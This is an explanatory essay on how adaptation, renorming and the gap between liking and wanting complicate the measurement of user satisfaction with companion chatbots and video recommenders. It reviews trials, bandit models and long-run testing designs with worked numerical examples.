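Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like, but someone with an addiction can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

An optimizer that treats continued use as a sign of satisfaction may be measuring wanting rather than liking. Suppose a woman opens a chatbot 10 times a week in January and 14 times a week in April, while her enjoyment of each conversation falls from 80 to 70. A company that counts visits will conclude that she has become more satisfied. Scale renorming can't explain this error, because the company never asked her for a rating.

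Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people every Friday whether they felt sad that their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Their main comparisons between friendly and cool versions, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| | Average lead of the friendly versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 5.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 | No clear change |
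| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Lead grew |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No clear change |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Compared at the end only |

Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the friendlier ones. But Kirk and colleagues note that the rise came from the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants faced a weekend without the chatbot, while on the fourth they were losing it for good. They could have been sadder that week without having become more attached.

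This also affects the researchers' attempt to find signs of dependency in individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would have been in this group by chance. The 23% is therefore no evidence that wanting tends to rise when liking falls.

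Comparing the versions is more informative, because everyone had the same last Friday. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cool one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. The difference was larger, one more in every 11, between a friendly version that discussed personal topics and a cool one that discussed policy.

The best evidence of wanting comes from the question about future AI companionship. People who had talked to a friendly version for a month rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek it, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. These answers are predictions, and the trial did not track what people went on to do. Dropout rates were similar for all versions, but the researchers paid participants for their time, so attendance cannot show how much they wanted to return.

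Kirk and colleagues also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took some extra time. About 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions than to cool ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

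The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being before and after the month. Friendliness had no detectable effect. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), so any benefit was probably small. The trial provides weaker evidence on whether talking to a chatbot helps at all, because it did not randomly assign anyone to go without one. People assigned to personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to policy.

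In a talk about this research, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described addiction-like patterns in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This roughly fits the averages for the friendly versions, but "addiction-like" overstates the evidence, since most people's liking rose across all versions. Kirk and colleagues think the larger risk for ordinary users is that chatbots take time away from healthier activities.

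### Habituation or a changed standard

Kirk and colleagues interpret the converging ratings as habituation to friendliness and growing appreciation of the cool versions. Judging from the trial's design, scale renorming could produce the same ratings, but the researchers did not test this.

Each participant talked to only one version. At first, people probably judged it against other chatbots they had used, but after a few weeks their own version may have become the standard. Suppose that how engaging people find the chatbot stays constant all month, at 66 points for the friendly versions and 55 for the cool ones. If people with a friendly version raise their standard by 3.2 points and people with a cool one lower theirs by 3.6, the ratings become 62.8 and 58.6. The lead shrinks from 11 points to about 4, as it did in the trial, even though nobody's enjoyment of the conversations has changed.

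Helpfulness ratings of the versions stayed stable relative to each other, which is evidence against one kind of renorming, in which people with a friendly chatbot grade everything more strictly. It isn't evidence against a change in how people rate engagingness alone. If people adopt their own chatbot as the standard, their helpfulness ratings shouldn't converge, because the versions were about equally helpful from the start.

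Repeated questioning can also change people's answers, as it did in the German panel. But users of every version answered equally often, so repeated questioning would make the groups' ratings converge only if it affected the groups differently, for example by drawing all answers towards the middle of the scale.

Participants who discussed personal matters also rated their mood just before and after each conversation. These ratings are better evidence for habituation, because people are unlikely to change how they use the mood scale within ten minutes, and a slower change would affect both ratings. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the second rating for the first. Friendly versions left people in a better mood than cool ones, by 2.5 points on average. But mood after talking to a friendly version fell by 0.12 points a session, which suggests that people were enjoying the conversations less, not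 just grading them more strictly.

The mood ratings give less support to the idea that people warmed to the cool versions. People rated these versions as increasingly engaging, but their mood after the conversations did not improve and may have fallen slightly, by 0.04 points a session. They may have found the chatbot more interesting without feeling happier, or they may have lowered their standard. The fall in ratings of the friendly versions could therefore be mostly habituation, and the rise for the cool versions mostly renorming. The evidence for this split is weak, because the difference between the two mood trends is small and could be due to chance.

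Comparing versions side by side at the start and end of the month would be a stronger test. Kirk and colleagues had already used a suitable method in a preliminary study, in which 297 people talked to four versions at once and ranked them by preference. If people preferred a friendly version to a cool one less often after using it for a month than they had at the start, they would have tired of its friendliness. If they preferred it as often as before, they would still be responding to friendliness, and a changed standard would be the better explanation for their falling ratings. The mood ratings would then help show whether the new standard had made the conversations less enjoyable or only lowered the scores.

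The preliminary study also asked what people would pay for a month's access, from £0 to £30. Repeating that question would be less useful here because someone who enjoys a chatbot less may still pay more for it if they want it more. It would have one advantage, which is that the meaning of a pound changes less easily than the meaning of a point on a scale of engagingness.

### Usefulness over five days

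Ratings of a chatbot don't always fall as people get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries, dealing with a past hurt and planning a difficult conversation.

Before the trial, everyone filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot received no information about the person or their previous conversations. Another received a summary of the person's previous conversations. The third received a description of the person that an AI model had written from the questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout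 did not differ significantly between groups. The analysis excludes seven of them who failed attention checks, leaving 992.

After each session, participants rated how useful, competent and appropriate the chatbot was and how close they felt to it. Perceived usefulness rose by 0.14 points a session in the control group, or a little over half a point between the first day and the last. The estimated rise was 0.04 points a session faster with memory and 0.02 faster with the questionnaire, but neither difference was statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for memory includes a rise about 70% faster than the control group's.

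Ratings of competence and closeness also rose in all three groups, while ratings of appropriateness stayed flat. The flat rating makes it less likely that people had become more generous on every question, as with helpfulness in Kirk's trial. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving a chatbot memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

The chatbot may have become more useful to people as they learned what to ask. They may also have expected little at first and lowered their standard to match what they got. If everyone discussed the topics in the order Akbulut and colleagues list them, the topics could also explain part of the rise. The first day's task would have been to describe an ideal relationship and the last to plan a difficult conversation, which seems better suited to practical advice. The analysis also leaves out everyone who quit,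 and people who found the chatbot less useful each day may have been more likely to quit.

In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, ratings of usefulness rose over five days of relationship advice, but in Kirk's four-week trial, ratings of helpfulness fell for personal conversations relative to policy debates. These results could both be true if people take a few days to learn what a chatbot can do for them and later run out of problems to bring to it. Akbulut and colleagues asked how much people liked the chatbot only once, after the fifth session, so their trial cannot show whether liking had begun to fall while usefulness was still rising.

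## How recommender systems respond when users tire of what they see

The chatbots in the four-week trial stayed the same while people got used to them. A recommender system, by contrast, which chooses the next video, song or article for each user, can respond to boredom by showing something else. If a company trains it to raise satisfaction scores, its response will depend on how people tire and on what their scores mean.

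*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. A line at the bottom of the screen reads, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. The app shows it on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, so the company receives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

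So few answers would hardly affect the training if they were mixed in with billions of clicks and viewing times. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate part of the model on the answers alone, so that it scores satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. A further training step pushes the main ranking model, which alone chooses what people see, towards the same order.

The researchers tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the app. Their measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and viewing time rose by about half a percent in both. They conclude that the method brings "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that. A month later, people might have been just as pleased, or they might have got used to the better videos and gone back to tapping "satisfied" only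 as often as they did before the test. Even a lasting gain wouldn't rule out habituation, because the system keeps learning from new answers and could be replacing videos as people tire of them.

### A standard that follows what people get

A simple model shows what a longer test might find. Let s be the quality of what someone sees in a given week, and r her reference point. As in Easterlin's simple model, her score is the difference between them:

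report = s − r

Each week, her reference point moves a fraction α of the way towards what she has just seen:

next week's r = r + α(s − r)

Suppose α is 0.2, both s and r start at 0, and the company makes a lasting improvement of one unit. Her report rises to 1. A week later her reference point has risen to 0.2 and she reports 0.8. Each later report is 80% of the one before.

| Weeks since the improvement | Report if quality stays at 1 | Quality needed to keep the report at 1 |
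|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

If the company waits until week ten to compare her with users who never got the improvement, it will find a difference of only 0.11 and may drop the improvement as useless. To keep her report at 1, the company would have to raise quality by another 0.2 every week, because her reference point rises at that rate.

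The second equation also implies that each report equals the coming change in r divided by α. Adding up the weeks gives

total of all reports = (final r − initial r) / α

A lasting improvement of one unit eventually raises r by one unit, so it adds 5 points to the total, whether the improvement lasts one year or twenty. In this model, an optimizer can increase the total only by raising people's standards, even though nobody designed it to.

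Adaptation and renorming would again produce the same reports, but latent satisfaction is s − r under adaptation and s under renorming:

| After ten weeks | Report | Latent satisfaction under adaptation | Latent satisfaction under renorming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality stayed at 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Quality rose by 0.2 a week | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The rising quality makes her better off every week under renorming, but only keeps her where she was in the first week under adaptation. If the company withdraws the lasting improvement in week ten, her report falls to −0.89 and then climbs back towards 0 under either account. She gets over the loss if she is adapting, but if she is renorming, she stays a whole unit worse off and her later scores won't show it.

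### How quickly people tire in experiments

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects experiments in which people repeatedly rated the same thing on a 100-point scale. Ratings of a song fell by 15 points between the 10-second mark and the one-minute mark. Ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days.

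Renorming could explain part of these declines, but it's hard to see why someone's standard for songs would rise much within a minute. The experiments give less support to the idea that the reference point catches up completely. After three days the students still had most of their pleasure in the sticker, and the studies were too short to show whether that pleasure would have disappeared.

Repetition can also make people like things more. In another experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each additional exposure raised their rating of a shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. A recommender that dropped every song after one play could therefore remove songs that people would have come to like.

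In Curmei and colleagues' model of hedonic adaptation, a person's tastes drift back to a fixed baseline, whatever the recommender shows. A better video keeps its advantage over a worse one, so the company has no need to keep raising quality. Whether people's boredom creates pressure to escalate thus depends on whether this model or one with a moving reference point describes them better.

### Planning for boredom and recovery

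Computer scientists study such choices as multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines. Each item is an "arm", and at every step the recommender picks one and receives a reward, such as a rating or a click. In the classic version, each item has a fixed average reward, so the task is to find the best item and keep recommending it, which works badly when people tire of what they see.

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) introduced a model in which an item's reward falls as the recommender shows it more and never recovers. Advertisements may work this way. If the rewards are known, the best strategy is always to show the item that would earn the most now. The difficulty is detecting that an item's reward has fallen. In one of the paper's simulations, item A always earns 0.5 on average, while item B earns 1 for its first 7,500 showings and 0.4 after that. A recommender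 that judged B by its average over all showings would never switch to A in the 30,000 steps, because B's average would still be 0.55 at the end. Levine and colleagues' method instead averages only recent rewards.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that picking the best item of the moment can fail if some items lose value with use and others with time. For example, a news story goes stale by tomorrow whether or not anyone reads it, while a song loses its appeal only when someone plays it. It can be better to show the story today and save the song, even if the user would enjoy the song slightly more now.

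People often enjoy a song again after a break. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), an item's reward depends on how long ago the recommender last showed it, so always showing the same item is a poor strategy. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) assumes that a longer break never makes an item less rewarding. The "recharging bandits" of Kleinberg and Immorlica (2018) are a special case in which the reward recovers fastest early in the break.

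Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, combine tiring and recovery. Every item has its own satiation level, which starts at zero and changes at each step:

next satiation = γ × (satiation + 1 if the item was just shown)

reward = b − λ × satiation

Here b is the item's reward when fresh, λ is how strongly satiation reduces that reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of satiation that remains after each step. The version above omits the random noise that Liu and colleagues add.

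Suppose a comedy clip is worth 3.75 when fresh and a cooking clip 3, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. A recommender has three slots to fill. If it picks the best clip each time, it shows comedy twice, and by the third slot the two clips are level at 3. Alternating does better:

| Order | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, comedy, cooking | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
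| Comedy, cooking, comedy | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 10.25 |

Showing cooking second gives 0.25 less at that moment, but the comedy clip recovers enough to be worth 3.5 in the third slot. The recommender has to plan ahead to find this order. Liu and colleagues prove that planning is unnecessary when all items are equally good and equally tiring, because picking the best item at each moment then cycles through them all, which is the best possible schedule. In other cases, the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of slots, so they propose planning a few steps at a time. Their method also requires an estimate of how fast each item tires people, which it gets by deliberately boring users with repeated showings of each item at the start.

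All this assumes that a lower reward means less enjoyment. If the viewer enjoys the comedy clip just as much each time but grades it more strictly, three showings would give her 11.25 points of latent satisfaction and the alternating schedule 10.5. Her scores would still be higher for the alternating schedule, at 10.25 against 10.

### Variety, rest and escalation

Suppose a man likes videos of bicycle stunts but has begun to tire of them. The recommender could add variety by mixing in comedy and cooking, give him a rest by leaving out stunts for two weeks, or escalate by showing riders who jump over wider gaps. These responses affect him differently, even if each raises his next satisfaction score by the same amount.

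Variety and rest both restore enjoyment in Liu's model, because satiation with stunts fades while he watches something else. A recommender can therefore keep him satisfied for years with videos of the same quality. In the moving reference-point model, he judges everything by one standard, so switching between equally good videos doesn't raise his score. His score rises only when a video is better or more intense than what he has got used to.

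Rest can't increase the total of his scores in that model either, so it doesn't help an optimizer that counts every score. After ten weeks in which quality rose to 3, his reference point is 2. If the app showed him only videos of quality 0 for the next ten weeks, his reference point would fall to about 0.2, and he would be easy to please again. But his scores over those weeks would add up to −8.9, cancelling nearly all of the 10 points gained during the escalation. He might also delete the app before his reference point fell.

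Escalation also makes ordinary videos disappointing. In week ten, he would give a stunt of quality 1 a score of −1, down from 1 at the start. When the app can no longer find more spectacular stunts, his scores will fade, as they do after any lasting improvement. People also want only so much intensity. In the chatbot trial, a moderately friendly version was more appealing than the friendliest one.

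Variety can sometimes be harmful. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed people only content in the direction their tastes had just moved. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so their tastes kept circling through the catalogue. Their ratings and the diversity of what they watched were both higher than with a standard recommender. A company tracking both measures would have seen an improvement, even though the recommender achieved it by continually changing what people liked.

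### Simulated agents that get used to food

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people habituate at all, and built simulated agents to find out whether it could be useful. The agents search a small grid for food, which is worth 1 point whenever they are on its square. They learn by trial and error from an internal reward, which the researchers can base on three things:

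- the points themselves
- the points minus what the agent has learned to expect there, so that a familiar reward counts for less
- the points minus a fixed aspiration level

The second is a form of habituation. The researchers searched for the mix that led agents to collect the most food, regardless of how much internal reward they got. When the food stayed in one place, agents that learned from the points alone collected 1,322 on average, habituating agents 1,447, and agents with a fixed aspiration 2,097. Most of the benefit came from comparison with the fixed aspiration. Every empty square fell short of that aspiration, which drove the agents to explore.

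Habituation helped more when the food moved from time to time. In that case, agents that learned from the points alone collected 840 points, habituating agents 1,483, those with a fixed aspiration 2,669, and those with both 2,846. A four-square version of the task shows why. An agent that never got used to the food would eventually value the food's square at 100 and stay there long after the food had gone. An agent with both habituation and a fixed aspiration would value the square at only about 1, so finding no food there a few times would be enough to make it leave.

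Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's internal reward as a simple stand-in for its happiness. On that assumption, the agents that find the most food are somewhat unhappy, and their dissatisfaction keeps them searching. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 for standing on any empty square, so it will probably never find the food. A designer who maximized internal reward would choose that agent, and a company that maximizes satisfaction scores could make the same mistake with people.

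A recommender could show people dull videos to lower their standard before a good one. If every video got a score, this wouldn't raise the overall score in the moving reference-point model, because the dull videos' low scores would cancel the gain. But the Kuaishou app usually doesn't ask people about videos they skip within a few seconds, so dull videos could lower the standard without lowering the satisfaction score. They would still reduce viewing time, which the company also tracks. Nothing in Li and colleagues' results suggests that this happened.

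### What deployed systems do

To show that a real recommender escalates, researchers would have to find that it shows the same people increasingly intense content, that the intensity rises faster than they would choose for themselves, and that it does so because they are bored. The Kuaishou test offers only weak evidence about novelty. In one part of the app, people watched 0.84% more videos but spent only 0.46% more time watching, so the average time per video fell slightly. The new system may have encouraged people to move on faster, or it may have recommended shorter videos. Li and colleagues don't report how new or how intense the videos were.

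Curmei and colleagues note that several theoretical studies predict that recommenders will push people towards extreme tastes, but audits of real systems found no strong effect, and one found that recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own. Some of the predictions follow from unrealistic assumptions, such as one model's assumption that a person's interest in a topic can grow without limit. The moving reference-point model has a similar weakness, since quality would have to rise forever to keep scores up. Still, audits of extremism can't rule out novelty-chasing, because a recommender could keep showing people new kinds of videos on a harmless topic, such as cakes, without showing them anything extreme.

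Higley and colleagues, who run the POPROX news service, wrote in 2025 that they knew of little or no published research on how users' experience of recommender systems changes over time. Companies may know more from unpublished tests.

Experiments on other products show that a change can lose its effect as people get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft's news homepage replaced a button for the Outlook website with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and total clicks on the page by 4.7%, but the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people clicked because they expected the old website, and stopped once they understood the change. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users.

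Probably nobody had enjoyed the new button in the first place, and the fading clicks only resemble hedonic adaptation. In another Microsoft test, a fault showed people a blank page, and views of that page soared because they kept reloading it. An optimizer that selected for early increases in clicks could favour confusing changes as well as novel ones. Effects can also grow as people learn to use a new feature, which Sadeghi and colleagues call primacy, and a short test would then underrate a good change.

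### Longer tests and groups kept on the old version

Running tests for longer is the obvious remedy, but the results can be hard to interpret because holidays and news events affect behaviour, people join on different dates, and those who have used a new feature on the most days tend to be the most loyal customers. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a design by Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) that avoids these problems with three randomly chosen groups. One keeps the old version throughout, one gets the new version from the start, and one switches to it later. The company then compares how the two groups with the new version behave in the same week.

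With the numbers from the moving reference-point model, people who have had the improvement for ten weeks report 0.11 and people who have just received it report 1. The difference of −0.89 measures how much of the effect has faded, and a holiday would affect both groups alike. The design is more complicated and needs many users, which is a drawback for a company like Microsoft that runs more than a thousand tests a month.

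Sadeghi and colleagues therefore propose a method that needs only two groups. They compare the gap between the new and old versions early in the test with the gap later on. In the same example, the gap falls from 1 to 0.11, which again gives −0.89. This method is more prone to error if the effect of the new version depends on the season. If a new recommender were good at choosing Christmas films, its lead would shrink in January even if nobody had got used to it.

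When an effect varies over time, Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend continuing the test until the effect settles, so that the company can judge the tested change by its long-term effect. That is sensible for clicks on a confusing button, but for satisfaction scores it's right only if the fading is adaptation. In the moving reference-point model, the effect of every lasting improvement on scores eventually settles at zero. If the cause is renorming, a company that followed this advice would discard real gains.

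A company can measure the combined effect of many small changes by keeping one group of users on the old version for a long time. Suppose it raises quality by 1 unit and then by 0.2 a week for ten weeks, testing each change as it is introduced. The initial gains in those tests add up to 3 points, but users with all the changes score only 1 point higher than the group that got none. The true gain in satisfaction is 1 point if users adapted to the improvements, but 3 points, as the short tests indicated, if they renormed the scale. The comparison also assumes that the group on the old version keeps its old standard. If people in that group see the new version on their friends' phones, their scores may fall and make the changes look better than they are.

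### Penalties for changing what people like

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, discuss how a recommender can also raise its scores by changing people's tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the app has more videos to match them. A system trained to maximize engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move people towards those tastes, and ordinary engagement measures don't penalize it for doing so.

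The method first estimates how a new recommender would change people's preferences, using a model trained on what they chose from earlier recommendations. It then compares the predicted preferences with a set the designers consider safe. For each chosen item, the distance is

value under the predicted preferences − value under the safe preferences

Suppose a man initially values a football video at 4 and an angry political video at 1. After months of political videos, he values them at 6. If the safe preferences are his original ones, the distance for a political video is 5. A company that subtracted the whole distance from the video's engagement score would value the video at 1 and go back to showing him football.

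Carroll and colleagues call the original preferences a very crude standard, since people's tastes change anyway. They instead propose estimating how preferences would develop if the recommender chose at random. They acknowledge that either standard will penalize some harmless changes. For example, if a woman discovered jazz through recommendations and now loves it, her new taste would count as a problem.

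Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove all users' tastes towards the same point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less. On their measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, and the short-term one did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalized recommender was trained to do well on that measure, so its lead doesn't show that real people would prefer it. They also pointed out that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

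The penalty works poorly when users get bored. Suppose a listener values a song at 5, hears it every day and now values it at 2. The distance is 2 − 5 = −3, and subtracting −3 from the present value gives 5 again. A recommender that applied the full penalty would keep playing the song as if she still valued it at 5. That would be right if she had only become a stricter grader, but it would annoy her if she was sick of the song.

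The penalty also wouldn't stop the kind of escalation in the moving reference-point model. By the man's original standard, a stunt of quality 3 is better than one of quality 1, so the penalty wouldn't keep the recommender from showing it. The penalty would help only if the more intense videos appealed to a taste he didn't have at the start.

### Choosing another target

A company could ask about people's experience over a longer period instead of about single videos. Higley and colleagues send POPROX subscribers a short survey every week, with topics that repeat every five weeks. Some questions cover one newsletter and others the whole past week, and surveys can also include questions about whether the service helps people explore and develop their interests. Very few subscribers have answered so far. A question asked only every five weeks would also miss much of the early fading, because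 in the moving reference-point model an improvement loses two thirds of its effect on the score by then.

Counting how many people keep using the app requires no survey, but people may want to return to something they enjoy less and less, as the chatbot trial suggested. If recommenders were scored on diversity, they would score well for offering useful variety, but Curmei's simulated recommender would also score well for shifting people's tastes.

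A company can measure some improvements without asking users, by counting how often videos stall, how often its app repeats a video that somebody has already skipped, and how often a title describes something the video doesn't contain. Fixing these faults may raise satisfaction scores for only a few weeks. If a fix is cheap to maintain, the company can keep it anyway, because it does no harm if users have adapted, and they still benefit if they have only renormed the scale. If an improvement is expensive, the company needs to know whether users still feel the benefit. It could ask some of them about their mood before and after they use the app, as the chatbot researchers did.
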